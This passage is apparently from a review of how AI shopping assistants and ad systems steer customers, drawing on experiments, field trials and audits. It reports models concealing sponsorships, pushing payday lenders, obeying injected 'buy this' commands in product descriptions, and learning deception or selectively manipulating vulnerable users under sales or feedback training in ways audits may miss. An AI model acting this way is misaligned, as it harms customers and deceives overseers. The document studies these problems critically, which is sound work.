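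Maier and colleagues also varied wealth and commission in 1,200 trials with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Customers with $500 got the sponsored recommendation 10–15% of the time, and customers with $200,000 got it 88–93% of the time. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most five percentage points. These rates are better evidence that the original pattern holds than the paper's regression, which it presents as a close match to the original. The intercepts are similar (0.81 and 0.86), but the two regressions scale their variables differently, so the similarity means little.

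The payday lender appeared in 96% of the downloadable models' replies and in all 200 replies from the OpenAI models. But these figures come from a keyword search that counts any mention of a lender or a payday loan, including a warning against one. Maier and colleagues estimate from 30 replies that this inflated the count by less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish that.

The repeat shows that the behaviour is common, but none of these 12 models is among today's strongest, so it does not show how the newest commercial models behave. Li tested the more recent GPT-6 Sol and found that a mild commercial instruction changed no choices. However, the session that recommended a product did not receive that instruction; only the session that wrote the questions did.

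### How much depends on the judge

The language model GPT-4o judged whether the replies in Wu and colleagues' second experiment concealed anything. Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same 1,000 replies to the request for a flight. GPT-4o counted 47% of them as recommending the sponsored flight, another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, counted 65%, and GPT-4o mini counted 71%. The judges disagreed even more about concealment. GPT-4o classified a third of the replies in the booking experiment as concealing a sponsorship, while gpt-oss-120b classified 5% that way.

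Small technical choices mattered as much. In one early run, the judge used up its word limit on reasoning before it gave a verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%. In another, the judge had access to the private reasoning of the model under test and counted the word "sponsoring" there as telling the customer about the sponsorship. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study.

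Judging advertisements is hard for models in general. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked eight leading models which of two placements of an advertisement was better, and even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the two versions swapped places. Judgments about which flight a reply recommends should be more consistent because the question is more factual. But the exact percentages in these studies still depend on the judge, so large differences between models are more reliable than small ones.

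### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues also tested what customers can do for themselves. They added one of four short requests to the customer's message and left the operator's system prompt unchanged. These are the rates at which the models then recommended the sponsored flight:

| What the customer added | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
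| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The request for a table almost eliminated the sponsored recommendations, whichever model judged the replies. The appeal to independence was least effective: three of the 12 models still recommended the sponsored flight about as often as before, perhaps because they treated the appeal as a prompt to role-play.

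The table itself may have contributed little. The most effective request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. Customers who know exactly what they want can say so, and the models will then mostly follow their instructions rather than the operator's mild suggestion. The outdoor shop's customer could ask for a table of every pack that holds a week's food, with weights and prices, and then for the lightest one. But many people use an assistant because they don't yet know what matters to them, so they can't give it such a rule.

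The remedy also works only if the better product is in the table. In this test the model had been given both flights, but a shop's search tool could leave pack A out of the candidate set, and the customer would then see a comparison of only B and C. No one tested whether the request still works when the model is under a firm order to sell.

Maier and colleagues call teaching people to make such requests the strongest remedy they measured. It lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 0%, while a system prompt instruction to serve only the customer lowered it to 26%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to operators, because that instruction didn't mention the cheapest flight. An honest operator could put the same sentence about tables and prices in the system prompt, which would also protect customers who don't know to ask. Maier and colleagues accept that teaching people to compare won't help someone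 in financial distress who asks about a loan, and think that only the model's own safety training can.

### Telling the model whom it works for

Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, to act only in the company's, or to weigh both equally. Most models moved in the direction of the instruction, but many fell well short of always serving the specified party. DeepSeek-R1's rate of sponsored recommendations ranged from 3% to 50% for one income group and from 51% to 99% for the other.

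Nearly every instruction about loyalty made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommend the sponsored flight more often, frequently over 90% of the time, even when they were told to serve only the customer. Any such instruction made Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning recommend it much less often. Operators therefore can't assume that "act only for the customer" will work, and have to test it on the model they use.

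Li cites another study of this question, *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* by Wadi and Ma (2026), which varied whom a shopping agent acted for. According to its subtitle, giving the model a role "induces sponsorship bias". If so, an operator could tilt recommendations by telling the model that it works for the shop, without naming any product.

A model that is reluctant to follow a mild suggestion may still follow a firm order. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 sold about as well as the strongest sellers, although it had less reason to object there because the sponsored books were no worse than the others on average.

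### Sales talk in product descriptions

Text from outside sellers can also sway an agent whose operator wants honest advice. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shoppers, describes this effect as well documented. Tang, Zhang and colleagues measured it in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), using a test called BiasRecBench, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. In the shopping part, a model chose among a handful of products, of which one met all of the customer's requirements and the others each missed exactly one. The researchers then added sales talk to one of the weaker products, without changing the product itself, and counted how often the model still chose the best one.

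A claim that the product had sold more than 10,000 units in the past month lowered accuracy most consistently, from 86% to 66.5% for GPT-4o and from 84% to 55.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. False links to a famous brand lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 10 percentage points. Mentioning a flash sale lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 86% to 68% but hardly affected the other three models.

Some of this text ordered the model to ignore the other options and buy the product. Gemini 2.5 Pro often followed the order, and its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 40.5%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did slightly better with the order than without it. Developers can probably train models to ignore such crude commands more easily than they can train them to ignore claims of popularity, which look like ordinary product information and are sometimes true and useful.

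The researchers deliberately made the products closely matched, and a separate test on job applications suggests that this matters. In that test, a false recommendation from an important person lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 85% to 73.5% when the best candidate was better on one of three criteria. When the best candidate was better on two, accuracy stayed at about 99%. Sales talk may therefore decide the choice between similar products without getting a plainly unsuitable one chosen. But such close choices are common in shops, where many products meet most of a customer's needs.

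Telling the models in the system prompt to beware of such influences and judge by quality reduced the damage. In the shopping test, the claim of high sales lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 8.5 points with this warning and 19.5 points without it. Training two smaller models on examples of good choices also helped in most cases. The researchers add that a dishonest developer could use the same kind of training to make a model favour particular sellers.

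### Steering that nobody ordered

In these tests, the operator either wrote a commercial interest into the prompt or had none. An operator can also train an agent on results, such as sales or customer ratings, without specifying how to achieve them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3%, but deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%, even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. Training for attention on social media increased engagement by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%.

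These are relative increases, so they don't show how much of the marketing was deceptive. The customers were simulated, so the same claims might not persuade real ones. The result still matters because the goal was sales and nobody asked for deception, yet some of the wording that raised sales was false or misleading.

Training models for user approval can have the same effect. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, rewarded models for positive reactions from simulated users, the equivalent of a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who responded well to these tactics. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else.

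The researchers designed the vulnerable users, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people are like them, but it does show how an audit could miss the manipulation. If 2% of a shop's customers are vulnerable, an auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none of theirs, and will most likely see only one, two or three, which look like occasional mistakes. The shop's ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the manipulation produces good ratings.

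### The operator's fault or the model's

Wu and colleagues call a model's tendency to pass over the sponsored flight "moral override", which assumes that siding with the customer is the right choice. An operator could reply that shops routinely tell their staff which brands to recommend, and that a model that ignored such requests would be doing its job badly. The model also can't see the rest of the website, which might disclose the commission next to the chat window.

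When a model does what the operator asked, most of the blame belongs to the operator, who wrote the instruction, knows what each sale earns and keeps the money. Wu and colleagues add that most models can be directed to serve the customer's interests, and conclude that websites as well as model developers should be held responsible for what their chatbots do. They want each company to prove that its chatbot puts users first.

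But several of the worst results went beyond what the operator had asked. GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight even when instructed to serve only the customer. The prompt about payday lenders allowed promotion only where it was necessary for the user's benefit, so the models that sent a person in financial trouble to one misjudged whether that condition was met. The travel site had asked the models to favour certain airlines, but not to conceal the commission. The developer is in the best position to correct these faults, but an operator who finds them in testing and launches the agent anyway shares the blame.

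Responsibility is harder to assign when the behaviour comes from training. An operator who rewards an agent for sales can foresee some overselling, and El and Zou's result suggests that adding "be truthful" to the prompt is a weak excuse. However, the operator may have started with a developer's model and hired a third company to train it. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an agent does, so it has no single master to be loyal to, and a particular harm is hard to trace to any one of them.

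Some writers prefer to settle in advance whom an agent serves. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes treating conversational agents as fiduciaries, people or firms with a duty to act in someone else's best interest. Such an agent would have to disclose any conflict of interest, and if the conflict was bad enough for the user, it could decline to answer and explain why. The Open Markets Institute's report *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* accepts a weaker rule, that an agent may work for a company as long as its users understand this. The bookshop experiment gives reason to doubt that understanding is enough, since the labelled assistant sold nearly as many sponsored books as the unlabelled one.

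*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) argues for agents that act for users instead of platforms. The outdoor shop's customer could then send her own agent, which would earn no commission on pack B, to compare the three rucksacks. That agent would still have to read the shop's product descriptions, and a line about how many hikers bought pack B last month might change its choice.

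## Field experiments in online shops

In a field experiment, a working shop randomly gives some of its customers an assistant and compares their purchases with everyone else's. The customers spend their own money and seldom know about the test, so they behave more naturally than people choosing a free book for a study. However, the shop decides what to test, and it usually cares most about sales.

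*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes seven field experiments run between September 2023 and June 2024 at a large online retailer that connects mostly small sellers with buyers in more than 100 countries. The company chose uses of AI that its managers thought promising. Two of the five authors consulted for the company during the project, and a third worked there.

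### A chatbot in place of no service

One experiment tested a chatbot that answered customers' questions before a purchase, for example about a product's features, price or delivery. In two months, 44,614 customers asked for help with products that the retailer itself sold. The retailer randomly sent about two thirds of them to the chatbot. The others received an automatic message that no customer service was available, which was the retailer's normal practice because it reserved its human staff for problems after a sale.

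| Outcome | No service | Chatbot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average spending per customer | $1.69 | $1.96 | +16.3% |
| Share of customers who bought something | 6.0% | 7.3% | +21.7% |
| Average spending per buyer | $27.96 | $26.70 | −4.5% (not significant) |

The gain in sales came from more people buying, not from larger purchases. It applies only to customers who had asked a question, so the chatbot would have raised the retailer's total sales by much less.

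The automatic message may also have annoyed customers and driven some away, which would make the chatbot look better than it was. Fang and colleagues therefore compared the chatbot with human staff, and found no significant difference in sales. Going by their figures, customers who reached a human spent about 12% more than those who got the message. Most of the chatbot's benefit therefore seems to come from giving customers an answer at all, and a shop that already answers questions would probably gain less. Sales were highest when the chatbot passed unresolved questions to a human. They were 25% higher than with no service and 11.5% higher than with human staff alone, although the second difference was only marginally significant.

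The chatbot raised sales by 28% among customers who had previously spent little with the retailer and by 7% among the rest, a difference that was also marginally significant. It helped slow-selling products more than popular ones, whereas models that recommend from memory favour famous items. This contrast may be because many of these customers had already found a product and only wanted to check something about it.

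### Information or persuasion

Four of the other experiments also measured sales:

| Use of AI | Compared with | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation | +2.9% |
| Adding product descriptions | Existing descriptions, if any | +2.1% |
| Writing marketing messages | Messages written by staff | +1.6% (not significant) |
| Rewriting titles for Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% (not significant) |

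Fang and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of better information from the effect of persuasion with their data. The retailer withheld the chatbot's conversations to protect confidentiality, so the researchers couldn't check whether the chatbot gave customers useful facts or just made products sound attractive.

In the experiment with product descriptions, the added text raised sales by 6.5% among products with English descriptions of fewer than 50 words, but products with longer descriptions gained nothing. This suggests that information mattered, because attractive wording alone should have helped both groups. However, the difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

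The larger gains among less experienced customers fit either explanation, because these customers have more to learn but may also be easier to persuade. None of the seven experiments measured trust, although co-author Dante Donati says in a Columbia Business School press release that AI makes shopping "clearer, simpler, and more trustworthy" for consumers.

### Questions during a livestream

An assistant may be particularly useful when the human seller is in a hurry. In livestream shopping, a presenter shows products on video while thousands of viewers comment and buy. Presenters often create a sense of urgency, and viewers return many of their purchases. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a platform that randomly gave some viewers an assistant to answer their questions. The University of Miami (2025) identifies the platform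 as Alibaba, which employs one of the paper's authors.

The assistant raised sales by 3% and lowered the return rate by 12.6%. Together, these results are better evidence that customers benefited than higher sales alone, because an assistant that talked people into bad purchases would probably have increased returns. In a separate online experiment, people with the assistant felt better informed but also interrupted, and the interruptions made them less certain about what to buy. The journal received the paper in February 2023, so the assistant almost certainly predates today's language models.

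Replacing human presenters with AI seems to help much less. UBC's *AI salespeople aren't better than humans… yet* (2025) describes a study of a fashion retailer's sales data, in which products sold barely better with an AI presenter than with none.

### A vendor's test on 100 websites

The largest recent test of a selling agent, reported in *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), comes from the company that sells the agent. The experiment covered 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites, including shops, hotels and service companies, between May and September 2026. The websites randomly offered visitors no agent, an agent called Javo, or an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The two agents had the same chat window, catalogue tools and rules. Twenty of the sites also assigned some visitors to their own human staff.

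Tannenbaum founded and runs the company behind Javo. He does not claim that anyone registered the study in advance or independently reviewed its statistics.

Javo is a smaller model trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. In one stage of training, it learned to prefer replies that had led customers towards a purchase or booking over those after which they hesitated or left. Similar rewards increased deception in El and Zou's simulations, but Javo's developers also trained it not to invent claims or discounts.

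| Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Javo and no agent | Revenue per visitor | 10.0% higher with Javo |
| Javo and GPT-5.2 | Share of chatting visitors who bought, booked or became a sales lead | 21.6% higher with Javo |
| Javo and GPT-5.2 | Revenue per visitor | 16.9% higher with Javo |
| Javo and human staff | Share of chatting visitors who bought, booked or became a sales lead | 11.26% with Javo, 11.20% with staff |

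These figures are hard to reconcile. If Javo earned 10% more than no agent and 16.9% more than the GPT-5.2 agent, then the GPT-5.2 agent earned about 6% less than no agent. A poor agent might distract people who were about to buy, but none of the paper's four studies directly compares the GPT-5.2 agent with no agent.

Only about 8% of visitors wrote to either agent. If Javo increased sales among these visitors by 21.6% without making their orders larger, they would have to account for nearly 80% of total revenue to raise it by 16.9%. Tannenbaum's planning assumptions imply that these visitors would make less than a third of purchases. The paper also gives the same number of visitors, 8.2 million, for a measure that covers all 100 sites and for one that covers only 85. Javo may well increase sales, but the size of the effect is doubtful until someone outside the company has checked the data.

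### Why comparing only chatting visitors is weaker

Random assignment makes two groups of visitors alike on average, but the visitors who choose to chat may differ between the groups because the chat window can affect who uses it.

Suppose the headphone shop divides 20,000 visitors equally between two agents, and 300 people in each group buy a pair. One agent has a small chat button, which 500 people click. Most of them have a serious question, and 50 buy. The other agent opens a large window that draws in 1,000 people, many of them only curious, and 60 buy. The first agent looks better because 10% of its users buy, compared with 6% for the second. Comparing everyone assigned to each agent would correctly show the same purchase rate of 3% in both groups.

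Tannenbaum avoids most of this problem when comparing the two AI agents. Visitors in both groups saw the same button and greeting, and wrote their first message before either model had produced any text. Almost equal shares of visitors wrote one, 8.07% and 8.06%. But the 21.6% describes only the people who chatted, so a shop can't tell from it how much more it would earn.

The comparison with human staff is weaker because the chat windows differed. Only 5.8% of visitors who were offered a chat with a human wrote a message, and they may have been more or less determined to buy than those who wrote to Javo. Tannenbaum acknowledges this.

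### Telling customers that the seller is a bot

A shop has less reason to disclose that it uses a bot if doing so reduces sales. The best-known evidence comes from *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), a study of tightly scripted sales calls made by either a bot or a human to more than 6,200 customers. Bots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. When the bot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

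INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, explains that the customers belonged to a financial services company. Some didn't learn that they had been talking to a bot until after the conversation or after buying. Late disclosure and previous experience with AI both reduced the loss of sales. Late disclosure suits the seller better than the customer, who finds out too late to take it into account.

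More recent evidence suggests a smaller penalty. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, tested calls that offered work to 11,000 Chinese truck drivers. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the bot identified itself as a bot at the start. Adding interjections and filler words made drivers more likely to respond and to show interest in the job, even when the bot had identified itself. These additions may put drivers at ease, but they could also weaken the disclosure by making the bot sound human again. Yan is a partner at the freight platform, according to *The Collaborative Research Results of Professor Dai Hongyan* (Central University of Finance and Economics, 2024).

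In Tannenbaum's experiment, both AI agents introduced themselves as AI, and Javo still sold about as well as human staff to the visitors who chatted. The experiment didn't test agents without this introduction, so it can't show how disclosure affected sales. But visitors who open a chat window in 2026 probably expect a bot, unlike people who answered sales calls in 2019, who probably expected a person.

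Knowing that a seller is a bot also doesn't tell the customer what it is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tests the two kinds of disclosure separately in an experiment where British participants talked to a chatbot that argued for a position on an issue. One group saw an "AI-generated" label, and another was told that the chatbot intended to persuade them. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion. However, these participants were giving opinions in a survey rather than shopping, and in the bookshop experiment a warning and labels reduced sponsored choices only slightly, if at all.

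### What returns and ratings can reveal

Higher sales don't show that customers are better off. The chatbot produced about one extra buyer for every 100 customers who asked for help at the retailer in Fang and colleagues' study. That buyer might have needed one fact before buying something useful, or might have given in to a sales pitch. The buyer might also have bought the same thing later or from another shop, in which case the retailer gained a sale but the customer may have gained nothing.

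Fang and colleagues therefore checked returns for a year after each purchase, as well as customers' ratings. The return rate was 2% higher with the chatbot, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 3,076 people had bought something, and the result is consistent with anything from a 9% fall to a 13% rise. Among the 1,008 people who left a rating, the share of four- and five-star ratings was 4.5% higher, a marginally significant improvement. The evidence is stronger for the added product descriptions, where more than 210,000 people bought something and the return rate fell by 3.9%.

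Comparing returns only among buyers has the same weakness as comparing only visitors who chat. The chatbot increased the number of buyers by about a fifth, and the extra buyers may be more hesitant and return more of what they buy. The return rate could then rise without any harm to customers who would have bought anyway. It could also stay level because better information for some customers offset bad purchases by others. Counting returns per customer assigned to each group would avoid this problem, although researchers would still need to consider the number of purchases.

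Returns mostly reveal products that arrive broken, don't fit or don't match their description. Sending back a $27 order from another country may also not be worth the effort. The outdoor shop's customer never hears of the lighter pack, so she would probably keep pack B and might give it five stars. Ratings also depend on what the agent led customers to expect.

Tannenbaum's safety checks have similar gaps. The return rate was 4.0% with Javo and 4.1% without an agent, and complaints were about equally rare. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages. They also looked for invented discounts, false urgency and pressure after a refusal. They had no category for recommending a worse product or leaving out a drawback, so an agent that steered every customer to pack B could pass these checks.

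Repeat purchases could show whether customers lose trust over time, but neither Fang and colleagues nor Tannenbaum measured long-term customer loyalty. Longer follow-up can matter, as a study of debt collection shows. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that borrowers whom an AI had called first had repaid 1% less of their original late payment a year later than borrowers whom humans had always called. They were also more likely to miss later payments. Repeat purchases are an imperfect measure of trust, however, because customers may return to a shop out of habit, and a satisfied customer who bought a rucksack may not need another for ten years.

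### What an experiment on regret would need

These experiments can't measure regret because they didn't record what each customer wanted or which other products would have suited them. They compared an assistant with no assistant, with human staff or with a different assistant. Unlike the bookshop experiment, they didn't vary the agent's aim.

The outdoor shop could randomly give half its customers an agent with no data on the profit from each rucksack, and the other half the same agent with an instruction to favour profitable ones. Before the conversation, every customer would answer the same short questionnaire about what they needed. The researchers would save the full catalogue, with that day's prices and stock, so they could identify suitable products the agent had left out.

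A month later, they could show buyers a neutral comparison of the rucksacks that met their needs and offer a free exchange, with a refund of any difference in price. The offer would have to be a surprise, since customers who expected it might choose less carefully. Salvi and colleagues did something similar when they revealed which books were sponsored and let people reconsider, but they offered a dollar in exchange rather than another book.

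The exchange would probably underestimate regret, because people become attached to what they own and may not want to bother exchanging it. It would also miss customers who left without buying a rucksack that would have suited them. To include these people in the comparison, the researchers would need to check their questionnaires against the catalogue. Still, if many more customers of the profit-seeking agent swapped their rucksacks, the shop would have evidence that steering had harmed them, even if returns and ratings had stayed the same.

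## Observation of deployed assistants and their advertising

Outsiders can study deployed assistants by reading the rules that companies publish, opening test accounts, buying advertisements and recording what appears on the screen. They can't randomly assign ChatGPT's users to an honest or a profit-seeking version, as a shop could with its own customers.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced on January 16, 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Goldman reports in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026) that Google had said two days earlier that it had no current plans for advertisements in its Gemini app.

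OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test covered logged-in adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. Subscribers to more expensive plans see no advertisements, and Free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day. Quartz reported that OpenAI asked some early advertisers to commit at least $200,000 and charged $60 per thousand views.

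In May, OpenAI opened a self-service tool that let smaller businesses buy advertisements too. By the end of August it had tens of thousands of advertisers, and ChatGPT carried advertisements in more than 40 countries. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports annualised advertising revenue of $1 billion, up from the roughly $100 million that Maier and colleagues mention for the first six weeks. The $1 billion figure scales up a short recent period to a full year, so OpenAI had not yet earned that much from advertising. That is about $83 million a month, or about a dollar a year for each of its more than one billion weekly users, many of whom see no advertisements.

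OpenAI's main rules have stayed the same since February. It labels every advertisement as sponsored, separates it visually from the answer, and promises that advertising does not influence what ChatGPT says. Advertisers get totals, such as views and clicks, but cannot see conversations. According to OpenAI's help pages, advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model, and advertisers can't "shape, rank, or alter" its responses.

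Other rules have changed quickly. At launch, OpenAI kept advertisements away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. In August it began to accept some advertisements for health and financial services. Southern (2026) counts four changes to the rules since March in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. The launch rule governs which conversations may carry advertisements and the August rule governs who may advertise, but an audit of either can soon be out of date.

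In March, OpenAI said that advertising had not affected its measures of users' trust and that people seldom dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures. Even with figures, this would be weak evidence that advertising does no harm, because people in the bookshop experiment rated the neutral assistant and the selling assistant equally highly.

OpenAI also said in August that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. On September 16 it launched a format called Sponsored Agents. If a business's own agent talks to the user, OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT's answers may not cover what that agent says. The bookshop's sales tactics could then appear inside a properly labelled advertisement.

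### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

By the time someone on the Free plan asks, "How can I build muscle?", advertisers have already written short cards for users to see, with titles of up to 50 characters and descriptions of up to 100. They can also write "context hints", which users don't see. These hints describe what the business offers, who might want it and when (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, *CHO-Bench*, 2026).

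The system ranks the advertisements using the conversation, the cards and the hints. The eligible ones then enter an auction that weighs relevance and price, and ChatGPT shows the winning card below its answer. In the textbook version of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score. For example, a meal company that bids $3 per click with a relevance of 0.5 scores 1.5, and a gym that bids $2 with a relevance of 0.9 scores 1.8 and wins. The gym pays $1.67 per click, the lowest bid that would have matched the meal company's score.

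When researchers asked ChatGPT this question, it showed advertisements for workout services, fitness equipment and meal delivery. The answer discussed protein, and one advertisement offered high-protein meals from HelloFresh, a meal-kit company. An answer can therefore prepare the reader for an advertisement even if no advertiser influenced the answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the hints help an advertiser. They had no access to OpenAI's system, so they used four other models to rank the advertisements for each question. Adding hints to one advertisement moved it up by 0.56 to 1.16 places on average, depending on the dataset, and made it 5 to 14 percentage points more likely to come first. Its competitors had no hints, so the advantage would probably shrink if every advertiser wrote them. Zhang and colleagues also didn't check whether the advertisements that moved up were more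 useful to the person asking.

The data the system uses to choose advertisements depends on the country and the user's settings. At launch, it could use the current topic, past chats and earlier reactions to advertisements. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a more limited version that uses the current question, rough location and device type, with further personalisation only if the user agrees.

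Advertisers can also use their own lists of people to target advertisements in ChatGPT. In October, the news site 404 Media bought ChatGPT advertisements to see how targeting worked, and Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) summarises what it found. An advertiser can upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, and OpenAI checks which ones belong to ChatGPT users. The advertiser can target these users if the list is long enough, but can use a shorter list only to exclude people. OpenAI told 404 Media that it requires at least 25,000 matched users, usually deletes the files within 24 hours, and doesn't reveal who matched.

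This targeting doesn't contradict the promise to keep conversations private, since the advertiser sends the data to OpenAI. But a user who sees a relevant advertisement can't easily tell whether it is based on the question, older chats or a shop's customer list.

### Other companies' assistants

Qiu and Mei collected the companies' official statements in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). This was the position in May 2026:

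| Assistant | Where paid advertisements appear | Other stated rules |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below the answer | Advertising does not influence answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | The whole conversation can trigger an advertisement, and an introduction explains the connection |
| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and, in some markets, within the AI-written summary | Advertisements come from existing search and shopping campaigns |
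| Meta AI | No paid placement disclosed in the chat | Conversations may affect advertisements on Meta's other services |
| Perplexity | None among its related products | Users can buy directly, and advertisers can't pay to appear among these products |
| Claude | None | Advertisers do not influence answers, and Claude adds no unrequested product placements |

Google's approach to advertising varies by product. It has carried advertisements in AI Overviews on desktop since May 2025 and had extended them to eleven more countries by that December. Its Gemini app still had no sponsored buttons in spring 2026, but Search Engine Land noted that Google had not ruled them out. According to Ji and colleagues, Google chooses advertisements using both the user's question and the AI-written summary. A summary that mentions noise cancelling could therefore lead to headphone advertisements even if the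 user asked only how to sleep on a plane.

Microsoft keeps its advertisements below the answer, but it introduces them with text that links them to the conversation, which makes them sound more like advice. The bookshop's selling assistants relied heavily on a similar technique, telling readers that a sponsored book suited them. An introduction could also help users understand why they are seeing an advertisement, and its effect probably depends on the wording.

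Anthropic's promise is the simplest to check, since any sponsored link next to a conversation with Claude would break it. But the promise covers only Anthropic's own assistant, not every agent that uses a Claude model. A shop can build its agent on Claude and tell it to favour profitable products, and Claude followed such an instruction in the bookshop experiment.

Qiu and Mei's comparison omits Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, although Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* lists it among the assistants that carry advertisements. Amazon has more interests to balance than most operators, because it runs the shop, sells its own brands, earns fees from other sellers and charges for advertising. If Rufus favoured one pair of headphones, an outsider would have trouble telling which of these interests was responsible, or whether the headphones were just a good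 match.

### An audit with 91 simulated accounts

The main independent evidence on ChatGPT's advertisements comes from *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026 by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaé Metaxa. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) call that study the only audit they know of that covers advertisements in a deployed chatbot.

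Lurie and colleagues ran a "sock puppet" audit, in which researchers operate invented accounts and compare what each one receives. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they created 91 accounts, using neighbourhood characteristics to represent users of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. The accounts used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations, about 1,400 per account. They received 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, or nearly three per 100 conversations.

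Retail and information businesses placed about 57% of the advertisements. Most of the advertisements promoted a company rather than a particular product. ChatGPT kept advertisements clearly separate from its answers, as OpenAI had promised.

Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive advertisements, whatever their race. The odds of receiving one were about 2% lower for every extra $1,000 of median household income. If that relationship held across the whole range, the odds would be roughly 64% lower over a gap of $50,000, although the published odds ratio of 0.98 is rounded, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 53% to 72%. The researchers found no statistically significant link with race, but they had too few accounts to rule one out.

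The audit can't show why income mattered. Advertisers may have selected certain areas, since OpenAI lets them target by location, or the system may have predicted that some users were more likely to click. The accounts' conversations may also have differed. Any of these could have happened without OpenAI deliberately targeting poorer people. People who see more advertisements don't necessarily get worse offers, but advertisers have more chances to influence what they buy. The gap may be wider among real users, because wealthier people can more easily afford a plan without advertisements.

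The marketing firm SE Ranking reports much more frequent advertising. According to *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026), the firm tried 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found advertisements on 25–30% of the commercial ones, about as often as in Google's AI Mode. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because prompts about buying things should attract more advertisements. SE Ranking has an interest in the subject because it advises businesses on how to appear in search results, so its figure is better treated as provisional until researchers repeat the count.

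### From suggesting to buying

Some assistants can now complete purchases. In September 2025, OpenAI began letting people buy from merchants such as Etsy, Shopify and Walmart without leaving ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. Personal agents can handle other tasks too. According to Fortune's December 2026 article *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things through accounts the user connects, and they compete with Meta's agent, Muse.

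A customer who receives a suggestion can still look at other products before paying, but if she lets an agent buy headphones for her, she may see only the pair it chose. A sponsored label then protects her only if the agent shows it before the purchase or considers it when choosing.

Sellers can also affect these choices without buying an advertisement. *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (Southern, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's shopping results draw increasingly on product feeds, the catalogue files that merchants supply. A feed can give an agent accurate prices and stock levels. It also lets merchants influence the information the agent has about their products, and the results may leave out shops that don't supply one.

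### Advertisements in the tools that agents use

An assistant without advertisements of its own can still receive them from a search tool. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for requests and results. An MCP server run by another company might return a list of headphones with a paid product at the top. The agent writes its answer from this list, so the user may never see the original.

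In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 public MCP servers. They sent harmless search requests to the servers' tools and checked the tools' descriptions and results for sponsored items and affiliate links, which pay the server's operator a commission when someone buys. They found evidence of advertising in 579 servers (0.57%), 226 of which returned advertisements in response to the requests.

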